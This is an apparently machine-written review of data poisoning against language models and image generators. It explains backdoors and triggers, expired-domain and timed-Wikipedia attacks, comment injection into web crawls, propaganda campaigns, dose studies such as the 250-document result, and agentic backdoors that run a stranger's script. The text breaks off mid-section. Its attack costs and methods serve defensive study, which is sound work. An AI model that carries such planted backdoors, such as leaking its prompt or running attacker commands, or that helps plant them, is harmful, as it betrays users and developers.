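# Defending generative models against data poisoning: methods, evidence and open questions

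## What poisoning is and what a defence must do

Data poisoning means placing content in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Any system that learns from examples is vulnerable to it. Generative models (the language models behind chatbots, and the image generators that draw from a written prompt) are especially exposed because their developers take so much of their data from the open web, where anyone can publish. A defender can try to keep the planted content out of training, or find and undo its effects in the finished model.

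### How the models learn

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) may need 11 trillion tokens. That is too much text for anyone to read and vet.

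Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset, usually of requests paired with good answers. Next comes preference training, in which people compare alternative answers to the same request and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people preferred, either using a separate model that predicts those preferences or directly on the compared pairs. Post-training means everything after pretraining, including safety training. Each stage has its own data, so each gives attackers a separate opportunity to poison the model, and each later stage can weaken what the model learned earlier.

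Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, learn from captioned pictures. In the version that Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, describe, an encoder compresses a picture into an array of numbers $z$, and the training procedure mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to give $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where the step $t$ fixes the proportions. The model $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy array, the step, and the caption $y$ in the numerical form $\tau(y)$ that a text encoder produces. Its task is to estimate the noise, and training minimises the average squared error:

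$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes its estimate of the noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt.

That formula doesn't require the caption to mention everything in the picture. If an object recurs in many pictures but in none of their captions, the model can still lower its error by learning to predict the object. Jang and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning SDXL, an openly available generator, on pictures of a toy in various places, with captions that left the toy out. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated from plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene".

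### What poisoning aims at, and what it is not

The best-known goal of poisoning is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. This feature is called the trigger, and it may be a word, phrase, topic or writing style. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the poisoned model to do. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a harmless backdoor for some of their experiments, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger.

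An attacker may instead want to shift a model's beliefs or preferences for every user, without a trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted some dialogues that favoured one brand of printer over another and others that got simple facts wrong. After full post-training, one of their models generated the false claim, in reply to a user, that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

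The remaining goal is degraded output. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes untargeted attacks that lower a model's overall performance. A developer who tests a model before release has a fair chance of noticing the drop. Both Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues therefore studied a narrower version, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. This version uses a backdoor to degrade output, so the goals overlap.

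The word "poisoning" also gets attached to things that call for quite different defences. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, object that the term is too loose by itself, since the thing poisoned may be training data, a store of documents, a tool description or an assistant's memory. Three neighbours of data poisoning matter most:

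- In prompt injection, the attacker's instructions reach the model while it is in use, typed by a user or hidden in a web page or email that the model processes. The weights do not change, and the influence lasts only as long as the text is in the prompt.
- Many systems look up documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. A planted document in the store can distort answers for months, but the operator can delete it. Deleting a poisoned document from a training set does nothing for a model that has already trained on it.
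- Model files can carry ordinary malware, which runs when somebody loads the file. Microsoft, in presenting a scanner for backdoored language models, treats this as a well-understood risk for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. A backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code to find. It is spread through the same tables of numbers that produce the model's normal behaviour.

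An attack can combine poisoning with retrieval. Zhang and colleagues imagine a website owner who puts a trigger on their own pages, so that any assistant already poisoned to respond to that trigger answers in gibberish when it retrieves one of them.

### Three attackers

How hard the defender's job is depends heavily on what the attacker can reach.

A web publisher can only put content online and hope that a developer collects it. Zhang and colleagues modelled this attacker as someone who can add documents up to a set share of the pretraining data, but does not choose where they fall in the training order, does not know the model's architecture, and has no control over post-training. The web publisher can inspect public datasets and the finished product, but nothing in between.

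A dataset supplier provides material for fine-tuning, perhaps as a contractor or by uploading a collection to a sharing site. This attacker sees and controls every example in the collection, including which answer goes with each request or which caption with each picture. In a scenario from Jang and colleagues, a company hides its logo in an attractive set of pictures, which strangers download and train models on. The supplier does not run the training. However, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure and can rehearse the attack on it.

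The web publisher and the dataset supplier are data-only attackers because neither controls the training procedure or the weights, whereas a model publisher controls both. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) considers a model publisher who alters the text encoder of an image generator and then releases the model on a third-party platform. Such an attacker can change the training objective as well as the data, and can test and improve the backdoor before releasing the model, but cannot control what the downloader does afterwards, such as further fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning. The distinction matters less to someone who has downloaded a suspect model, since the hidden behaviour is in the weights either way.

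He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, doubt that data-only attackers are realistic. They argue that developers clean web text thoroughly and supervise the making of their post-training data, and that the attacker loses control of the poison once it enters the pipeline, where later stages may dilute it. Their doubt is reasonable, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, three of four kinds of pretraining poison still had a measurable effect after post-training. The exception was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

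### Where a defender can act

The defender has more than one chance, and sees something different at each.

| Point of action | What the defender can observe | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Where data or a model came from, and whether a file matches its published fingerprint | Whether the content was harmful before its publisher took the fingerprint |
| Filtering | Every training sample, alone or beside others | What a model will learn from the samples together |
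| Training | The samples, and how the model responds to them as it learns | The trigger and the target behaviour |
| Inspection | The weights, the model's internal activity, and its output on any test prompt | The trigger and the target behaviour, and often the training data |
| Repair | The weights, usually with a small set of trusted samples | Whether the backdoor has gone, if nobody knows the trigger |
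| Monitoring | Real prompts and real outputs | Any behaviour that no user has yet set off |

Few defenders hold all of these positions. Vassilev and colleagues note that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the product. The company that pretrains a model can filter its data but may never see how customers use the model. A firm that downloads the model has the weights but not the training data. A customer who rents access over the internet has neither, so cannot run a tool like Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model files.

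The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences along the same lines: some remove suspicious samples before training, some limit the influence of poison during training, and some work on the finished model with access to its weights and a small clean dataset. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies language models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, is typical of the last case. It realistically assumes that the defender has the weights and perhaps a few verified samples, but does not know the poisoned data, the trigger or the target behaviour. For those who cannot inspect or repair a model with confidence, Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating it as an untrusted component and building the application to limit the damage from bad output.

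### Measuring an attack and a defence

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model shows the target behaviour. Detectors are measured by recall, the share of poisoned items they flag, and false positive rate, the share of clean items they flag.

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 10,000 samples, of which 100 are poisoned. A filter flags 90 of the poisoned samples and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, so its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. The developer removes everything the filter flagged, trains on the rest, and tests the model on 200 prompts that contain the trigger. If the target behaviour appears in 30 of them, the attack success rate is 15%.

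Fewer than a third of the 288 discarded samples were poisoned, even though those figures look respectable. If the same 100 poisoned samples were among 10 million, the same filter would discard about 200,000 clean samples to catch 90 poisoned ones. Recall can also hide how many poisoned samples get past the filter. That number is what matters, because Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents, as few as 250, was enough to poison models across the sizes they trained. Recall also means little without the false positive rate, because a filter that flags everything has perfect recall. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* avoids this problem by reporting recall at a false positive rate of at most 5%, both on average and for the worst of its 11 test settings.

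A low attack success rate is not enough either, if the defence has ruined the model. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured clean accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally without the trigger, and near-trigger accuracy, which is how often it does so when the prompt contains a similar-looking but different phrase. Comparisons between papers are riskier still, because "success" can be defined in different ways. When the attack aimed to produce gibberish, Zhang and colleagues counted a response as a success if its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, exceeded 100 according to a separate language model. When the attack aimed to shift the model's preferences, they counted a success if the model gave the attacker's answer even a slightly higher probability than the alternative.

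### Why generated output is harder to defend

Much of the thinking about poisoning comes from work on classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. In an early demonstration that Fendley and colleagues recount, stickers on pictures of stop signs caused a model to misclassify the signs. If a classifier has ten labels, the defender knows that the attacker wants one of ten outcomes, and can check for each label whether some small change to the input makes the model choose it.

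A generative model has no such list. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces how backdoors moved from forcing a label to steering the sentiment of a text, writing exploitable code, and complying with harmful requests. Fendley and colleagues conclude that the division into targeted and untargeted attacks no longer covers the range of attacks, and they describe some target behaviours by a function that scores the output, for instance on whether it contains an insult. The defender usually does not know the function the attacker has in mind, and so cannot use it to score outputs.

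There is also no single correct answer to compare the output with. Many different poems can satisfy the same request, and code with a planted weakness may run perfectly well. Microsoft reports that its scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, because the scanner can measure the resulting collapse in the output's normal randomness. The scanner has more difficulty with open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code in many different forms.

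Poisoning is hardest to defend against when no single output is harmful on its own. One recommendation of a particular printer is unremarkable, and so is one picture of a backpack with a logo on it. The poisoning shows only in how often such outputs appear, so the defender has to know what to count. Jang and colleagues could measure their attack because their detector had reference pictures of the logo, but a defender would first have to suspect that logo.

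Good results in a published test therefore leave three questions about any defence. Does it still work when the attacker knows how it operates and designs the poison around it? Does it work against attacks that nobody has yet described? Do laboratory results hold in a real pipeline, where datasets are far larger, training has several stages and every clean sample the defence discards is a loss?

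## How planted content reaches a training set

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an outsider with little money could get chosen content into the datasets that developers use. They found two ways, both of which depend on timing.

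### Expired domains and timed edits

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes this arrangement for CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The images at the listed addresses can change while their captions stay the same. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

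Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, and they examined ten datasets for vulnerability to it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, expired domains costing less than $1,000 hosted 0.1% of its images, because the dataset had taken nearly a year to collect. The team bought some of the expired domains, returned an error message in place of each picture, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches images to text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

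Carlini and colleagues' other attack, frontrunning, works on Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, not on the live site. In 2022 the snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict to within about an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before that moment would stay in the snapshot even if an editor reverted it soon afterwards. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though bans and limits on editing would lower the figure in practice. In other languages the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

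The researchers proposed a fix for each attack. To guard against swapped pictures, a dataset's maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each picture (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), and the download tool discards any picture that does not match its hash. Six datasets adopted this, including LAION-400M, and the researchers added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the download requests they had logged. Three comparable datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

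Checking each image against its original hash stops the attack completely, but it also discards many clean images. Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode images, so a developer who required a match would discard about 62% of those still available. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would save most of the discarded images, but an attacker can build a harmful image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

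For Wikipedia, they suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5% of them from a badly timed edit. A more thorough option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but it is unclear whether it adopted either remedy. Its engineers confirmed on Wikimedia Phabricator, a public task tracker, that they had stopped the mid-month snapshot in January 2026. Snapshots are now monthly, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but the monthly schedule itself implements neither remedy.

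### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who targets the Common Crawl portion but owns none of the pages in it. The attacker uses software to post comments under strangers' articles, hoping that some end up in a training set.

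They estimate the chance of this as a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took archived pages, replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran a standard tool that reduces a web page to plain text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The third is the chance of passing Dolma 3's curation. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, language checks let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% got through in all. Multiplying the three gives

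$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. (Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, which their stage figures do not reproduce.) To place $n$ documents at an inclusion probability $p$, the attacker must try $n/p$ pages. For 250 documents, the number that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, that comes to roughly 190,000.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who picks only pages with comments can drop the first factor, and then needs about 6,300 successful postings. However, the 3.4% figure covers all pages that show comments, including those that don't accept them from strangers. In Graf and colleagues' breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. Counting only those would cut the inclusion probability to about 0.03% and raise the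 number of attempts to about 820,000. The estimate also leaves out spam protection on the server and the chance that the crawler never returns to the page after the comment goes up. For ethical reasons, the team posted nothing on real sites, but they confirmed on their own test sites that a posted comment reaches the extracted text.

Curation removed planted comments at nearly the same rate as ordinary ones, of which 7.2% survived. This is expected of filters that judge whole pages, since a 37-word comment changes little about a page. Graf and colleagues also gave the attacker some knowledge of the defence by having a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had passed. Survival did not improve significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but an attacker who knows the filters could instead choose pages that are more likely to pass.

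Advertisements did not prove to be a workable way to plant text in Common Crawl. Automated ad networks also put strangers' content on other people's pages, but the ads load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores the page without running it. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million ad slots. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

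Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training, which removes certain kinds of poison almost entirely. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed every filter. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to output gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents. In examples meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%, but the harmful content in 70%. Planted claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. A rewriter that preserves meaning will also preserve false claims, so rewriting is much more useful against artificial triggers than against propaganda.

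The estimate rests on one curation pipeline, and pipelines differ enormously in how much they keep. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran text from a poisoning service through reproductions of three public pipelines. C4 kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb 13.0% and DCLM-baseline 0.1%. Small formatting changes can also decide whether text is kept. When the researchers generated their own nonsense pages, FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of them, but only 16.4% after the full stop at the end of each paragraph was removed. In both tests, the results did not depend on whether the text was true.

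### What planted comments do to a model

For the attack to work, planted text that reaches the corpus must also affect the trained model. To test this, Graf and colleagues trained models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text, mixed with short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. They measured the effect with pairs of answers that differed only in swapped company names, recording how often the model gave the attacker's version the higher probability. Unpoisoned models did so for 51% to 57% of pairs. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, at two shares of the training tokens.

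| Model size | 0.1% poison, after pretraining | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after pretraining | 0.001% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

In the largest model, fine-tuning reduced a shift of 19 points to 2.6. It removed the shift entirely in that model when the poison had no labels marking question and answer, and so looked more like a normal comment. Each pair of companies was tested on only 20 held-out questions, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence. Still, ordinary fine-tuning erased more of the preference in larger models, a trend that favours defenders. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Zhang, Rando and colleagues that planted preferences outlast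 full post-training. The two studies used different training recipes, so the disagreement is unresolved.

The doses in this experiment were also much larger than the inclusion estimate suggests. The 1.3B model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments of the length Graf and colleagues tested. By their survival figures, an attacker would have to post some 250,000 comments to get that many through. For the 65M model, 0.001% is only about 500 comments, and the shift was just 3 points. Larger models saw more copies at the same rate, which may also explain why the lowest rate shifted them more.

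### Real attempts

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison Conceptual Captions or LAION-400M, and found none. More recent campaigns have not needed expired domains, because the people behind them publish on sites they control and wait for crawlers to collect the content.

Some of these people object to AI companies taking their work. Poison Fountain, the service whose text Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran through the three pipelines, lets website owners answer AI crawlers with fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. Other tools, called tarpits, trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 322 samples from Poison Fountain by hand and found errors in 68% of them. They then searched the six monthly Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026 and found 564 distinct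 documents from Poison Fountain and two tarpits. The tools' developers ran all three sources themselves, so the search does not show that ordinary website owners have got much of this material into the archive.

Planted pages that reach a web archive do not always reach a training set. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset. Among more than 443 million documents, they found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes, though Common Crawl had captured 36 in the same period. Planted code may get through more easily. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary source files from GitHub. That test assumes somebody uploads the code to public repositories, and the team trained no models on any of this material.

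The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish huge volumes of Russian state propaganda. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, called the practice "LLM grooming", and its staff explain the term in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to Riddle Russia, the French agency Viginum also documented people inserting links to the network into Wikipedia articles.

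In a March 2025 test, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories from the Pravda network. Gizmodo reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of answers and debunked them in 48.22%, and that seven chatbots cited Pravda articles directly. Those citations point to retrieval rather than training, and Meduza (2025) quoted NewsGuard as describing an infiltration of the chatbots' "retrieved data". Many readers nonetheless took the test as proof that the campaign had worked.

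*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), provides better evidence about training. It found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To test whether a model had learned such material, the investigators gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. The investigators could not test the Pravda material this way because most of it appeared after the model's training data ends.

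The same test found no trace of Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The archive had stored only empty pages for articles from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, because their text, like that of the advertisements, loads only in a browser. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is true in the sense that it contains propaganda. However, none of these investigations shows that planted training data changed how a deployed model answers its users. A model that can recite an article from its opening line does not necessarily repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about Ukraine, and models also learn to recite plenty of text that nobody planted.

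### Checking sources, and what it costs

The controls developers could apply at the source differ in what they discard. The most direct defense against planted comments is to strip comments out when extracting a page's text, or to filter them more strictly than the article above them, as Graf and colleagues recommend. Stripping comments keeps the article but loses anything useful that people wrote below it. On a forum, however, the discussion is the whole page, and removing it would remove most of what a model can learn there about how people explain things to one another. Neither measure stops an attacker who owns the site.

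Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This doesn't require judging the text, which is useful when planted text reads like any other. However, it penalises a careful article for having an open comment form, while a propaganda site with no comments would keep its full weight.

A developer can also compare successive snapshots of a page and treat new material from users as riskier. But many web pages change for harmless reasons. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M's images with their own download a few months later, 175 million had changed. They checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. A rule that flags changes would therefore flag mostly harmless ones, and it would miss pages poisoned before their first snapshot.

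A supplier's signature on a dataset lets anyone verify who supplied it and that nobody has altered it since, without having to judge its content. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposed signatures because statistical detection of poison always produces some false positives and false negatives. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image classifiers, recommends comparing a dataset's hashes with those of a canonical copy, and stresses that this copy must be guaranteed clean. That requirement is reasonable for a fine-tuning set from a known contractor, but Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with.

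One proposed defence for the open web is to trust a claim only if it appears on many different sites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, which would probably stop someone who has bought a few expired domains. But the Pravda network already consists of many sites repeating the same stories. Small languages are especially exposed because an attacker needs less text to outweigh the honest sources.

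Blocking sites known to carry planted content removes almost no clean data. DFRLab urges developers to audit Common Crawl for such material before training on it, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest watching the forums where users of poisoning tools announce their sites. All three sources they found in Common Crawl had appeared in such posts. A blocklist works only for campaigns that someone has noticed.

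If poison gets through, a developer may want to trace a bad behaviour back to the samples that caused it. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2022 paper, *Poison Forensics*, on doing this for neural networks. DFRLab's test suggests that tracing is easy when the model recites a source, because an investigator can search for the text. A changed preference leaves no quotation to search for. Fingerprints of known poison will not always help either, because Poison Fountain writes new text for every request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had to use crawl records instead, and matched their one page in FineWeb to Common Crawl's capture to the second. A developer can trace poison this way only if it has kept the address and collection time of every document, and can start only after somebody has noticed a problem.

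It is unclear whether provenance checks could cover the open web without discarding most of it, though developers already discard most of it for other reasons. Of the raw Common Crawl pages that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested, C4's pipeline kept 15.3%, FineWeb's 8.7% and DCLM-baseline's 0.2%, partly because only 28.1% of the pages were in English. A provenance rule might therefore remove little extra text if curation would have rejected most of the same pages anyway. But it might instead remove the small independent sites that make web data varied, leaving a corpus drawn from a few large publishers. The studies described here do not measure how much text, or how much of the planted content, would remain after such a rule.

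## How many poisoned samples a model needs

How much poisoned data a filter must catch depends on how much it takes to harm the model. Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 poisoned documents to a corpus of a billion. If a backdoor required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, the attacker would be about 990,000 documents short, and the developer would hardly need a filter. If around 100 documents were enough regardless of corpus size, the filter would have to catch more than 99% of the poisoned ones. As corpora grow, attackers would need to plant more documents only if the threshold is a percentage of the corpus.

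Earlier research on pretraining mostly assumed that attackers poison a percentage of the training data. Anthropic argues that, for large models, this would require more poisoned text than would probably ever exist.

### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times.

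The attack aimed to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure without fine-tuning. The researchers had each model continue 300 held-out passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's charts show that with 250 documents the attack took effect latest and most weakly in the smallest model, so 250 may be close to the minimum for that model. With 500, the curves for all four sizes nearly coincide.

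The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make up this share of the largest corpus:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The poisoned share was 0.0035% for the 600M model at its standard corpus size, more than twenty times as high, but the attack worked no better. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest corpus would have to plant about 155,000 such documents.

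In the main comparison, the larger models also saw more clean text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset a real dilution effect. The runs with half and double the usual data separate the effect of model size from that of clean text, but only over a fourfold range and only for the smaller models. Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with published intermediate versions. They poisoned it at three points in its training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (a batch is the group of samples used for each update of the weights), with the backdoor that switches from English to German. The backdoor took about four fully poisoned batches to implant each time, however much clean text the model had already seen.

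Those four batches contained roughly 4,000 samples, so the figure of 250 does not hold in every setting. In other Pythia runs, the model needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that a model also needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

The experiments also did not vary the length of the documents. The estimate that an attacker would have to try 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a corpus assumes that a 37-word comment has the same effect as a 1,680-token document. If the effect depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker would need to get about 8,000 comments into the corpus instead of 250.

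### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. They increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, and the number of poisoned samples still largely determined the attack success rate. A formula they fitted to the results shows how little the size of the dataset mattered. With $n$ samples in total and $\beta$ poisoned ones, the attack success rate was roughly

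$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 30 poisoned samples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The required number grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. Other formulas could fit the same points, so this one may not hold far beyond the tested range.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, mattered more. When the team taught GPT-3.5-Turbo the German-switching backdoor through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, between 50 and 90 poisoned samples raised the attack's success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 increased the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

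In the Llama experiment, the researchers always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned samples, so the data they increased a hundredfold consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data barely dilutes a backdoor, but it does not show the effect of adding clean data about the same subject as the poison.

### What clean training and safety training did

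Souly and colleagues did not train the 250-document models further, so their evidence on whether a backdoor lasts comes from their other experiments. In Pythia, a German-switching backdoor that had worked almost every time faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. How quickly it faded depended on how the poison had been spread across batches, in a way the team could not explain. Clean training also made one of these backdoors more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language for phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped, which makes the backdoor harder to find by accident.

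When all the poisoned samples came first, fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean samples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

The researchers then imitated safety training by treating German as the forbidden behaviour and fine-tuning poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. This is encouraging, but the examples trained directly against the target behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker wants has to rely on ordinary safety training, which may not cover it.

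The study did not test the largest models. The estimated training corpus for a 520-billion-parameter model is 11 trillion tokens, about 42 times the largest corpus it used. The behaviours it tested, producing gibberish and switching language, are also simple. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors in code or for bypassing safety training, which earlier work found harder to achieve.

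### Surviving a full post-training pipeline

Zhang and colleagues had already tested in 2024 whether poisoning persists through later training, using models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The backdoor that produced gibberish persisted best, affecting up to 100% of answers when the trigger was present. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions, also persisted. In models above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more text than a hand-written attack did on unpoisoned models. Planted preferences and false facts also persisted. Only the backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed, though it often made answers incoherent.

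The 2024 study tested smaller shares of poisoned data only for gibberish output. The behaviour persisted when 0.001% of the corpus (1 million tokens) was poisoned, but there was no clear effect at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' threshold for gibberish falls within that range, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents). The agreement is suggestive, but every model in the 2024 study trained on the same amount of text, so the study cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens or their percentage of the corpus.

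In the closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent issues one fixed command that downloads and runs a stranger's script. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a 100-billion-token corpus, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The post-training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks. They counted a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt, so their figures look higher than a single-attempt rate would.

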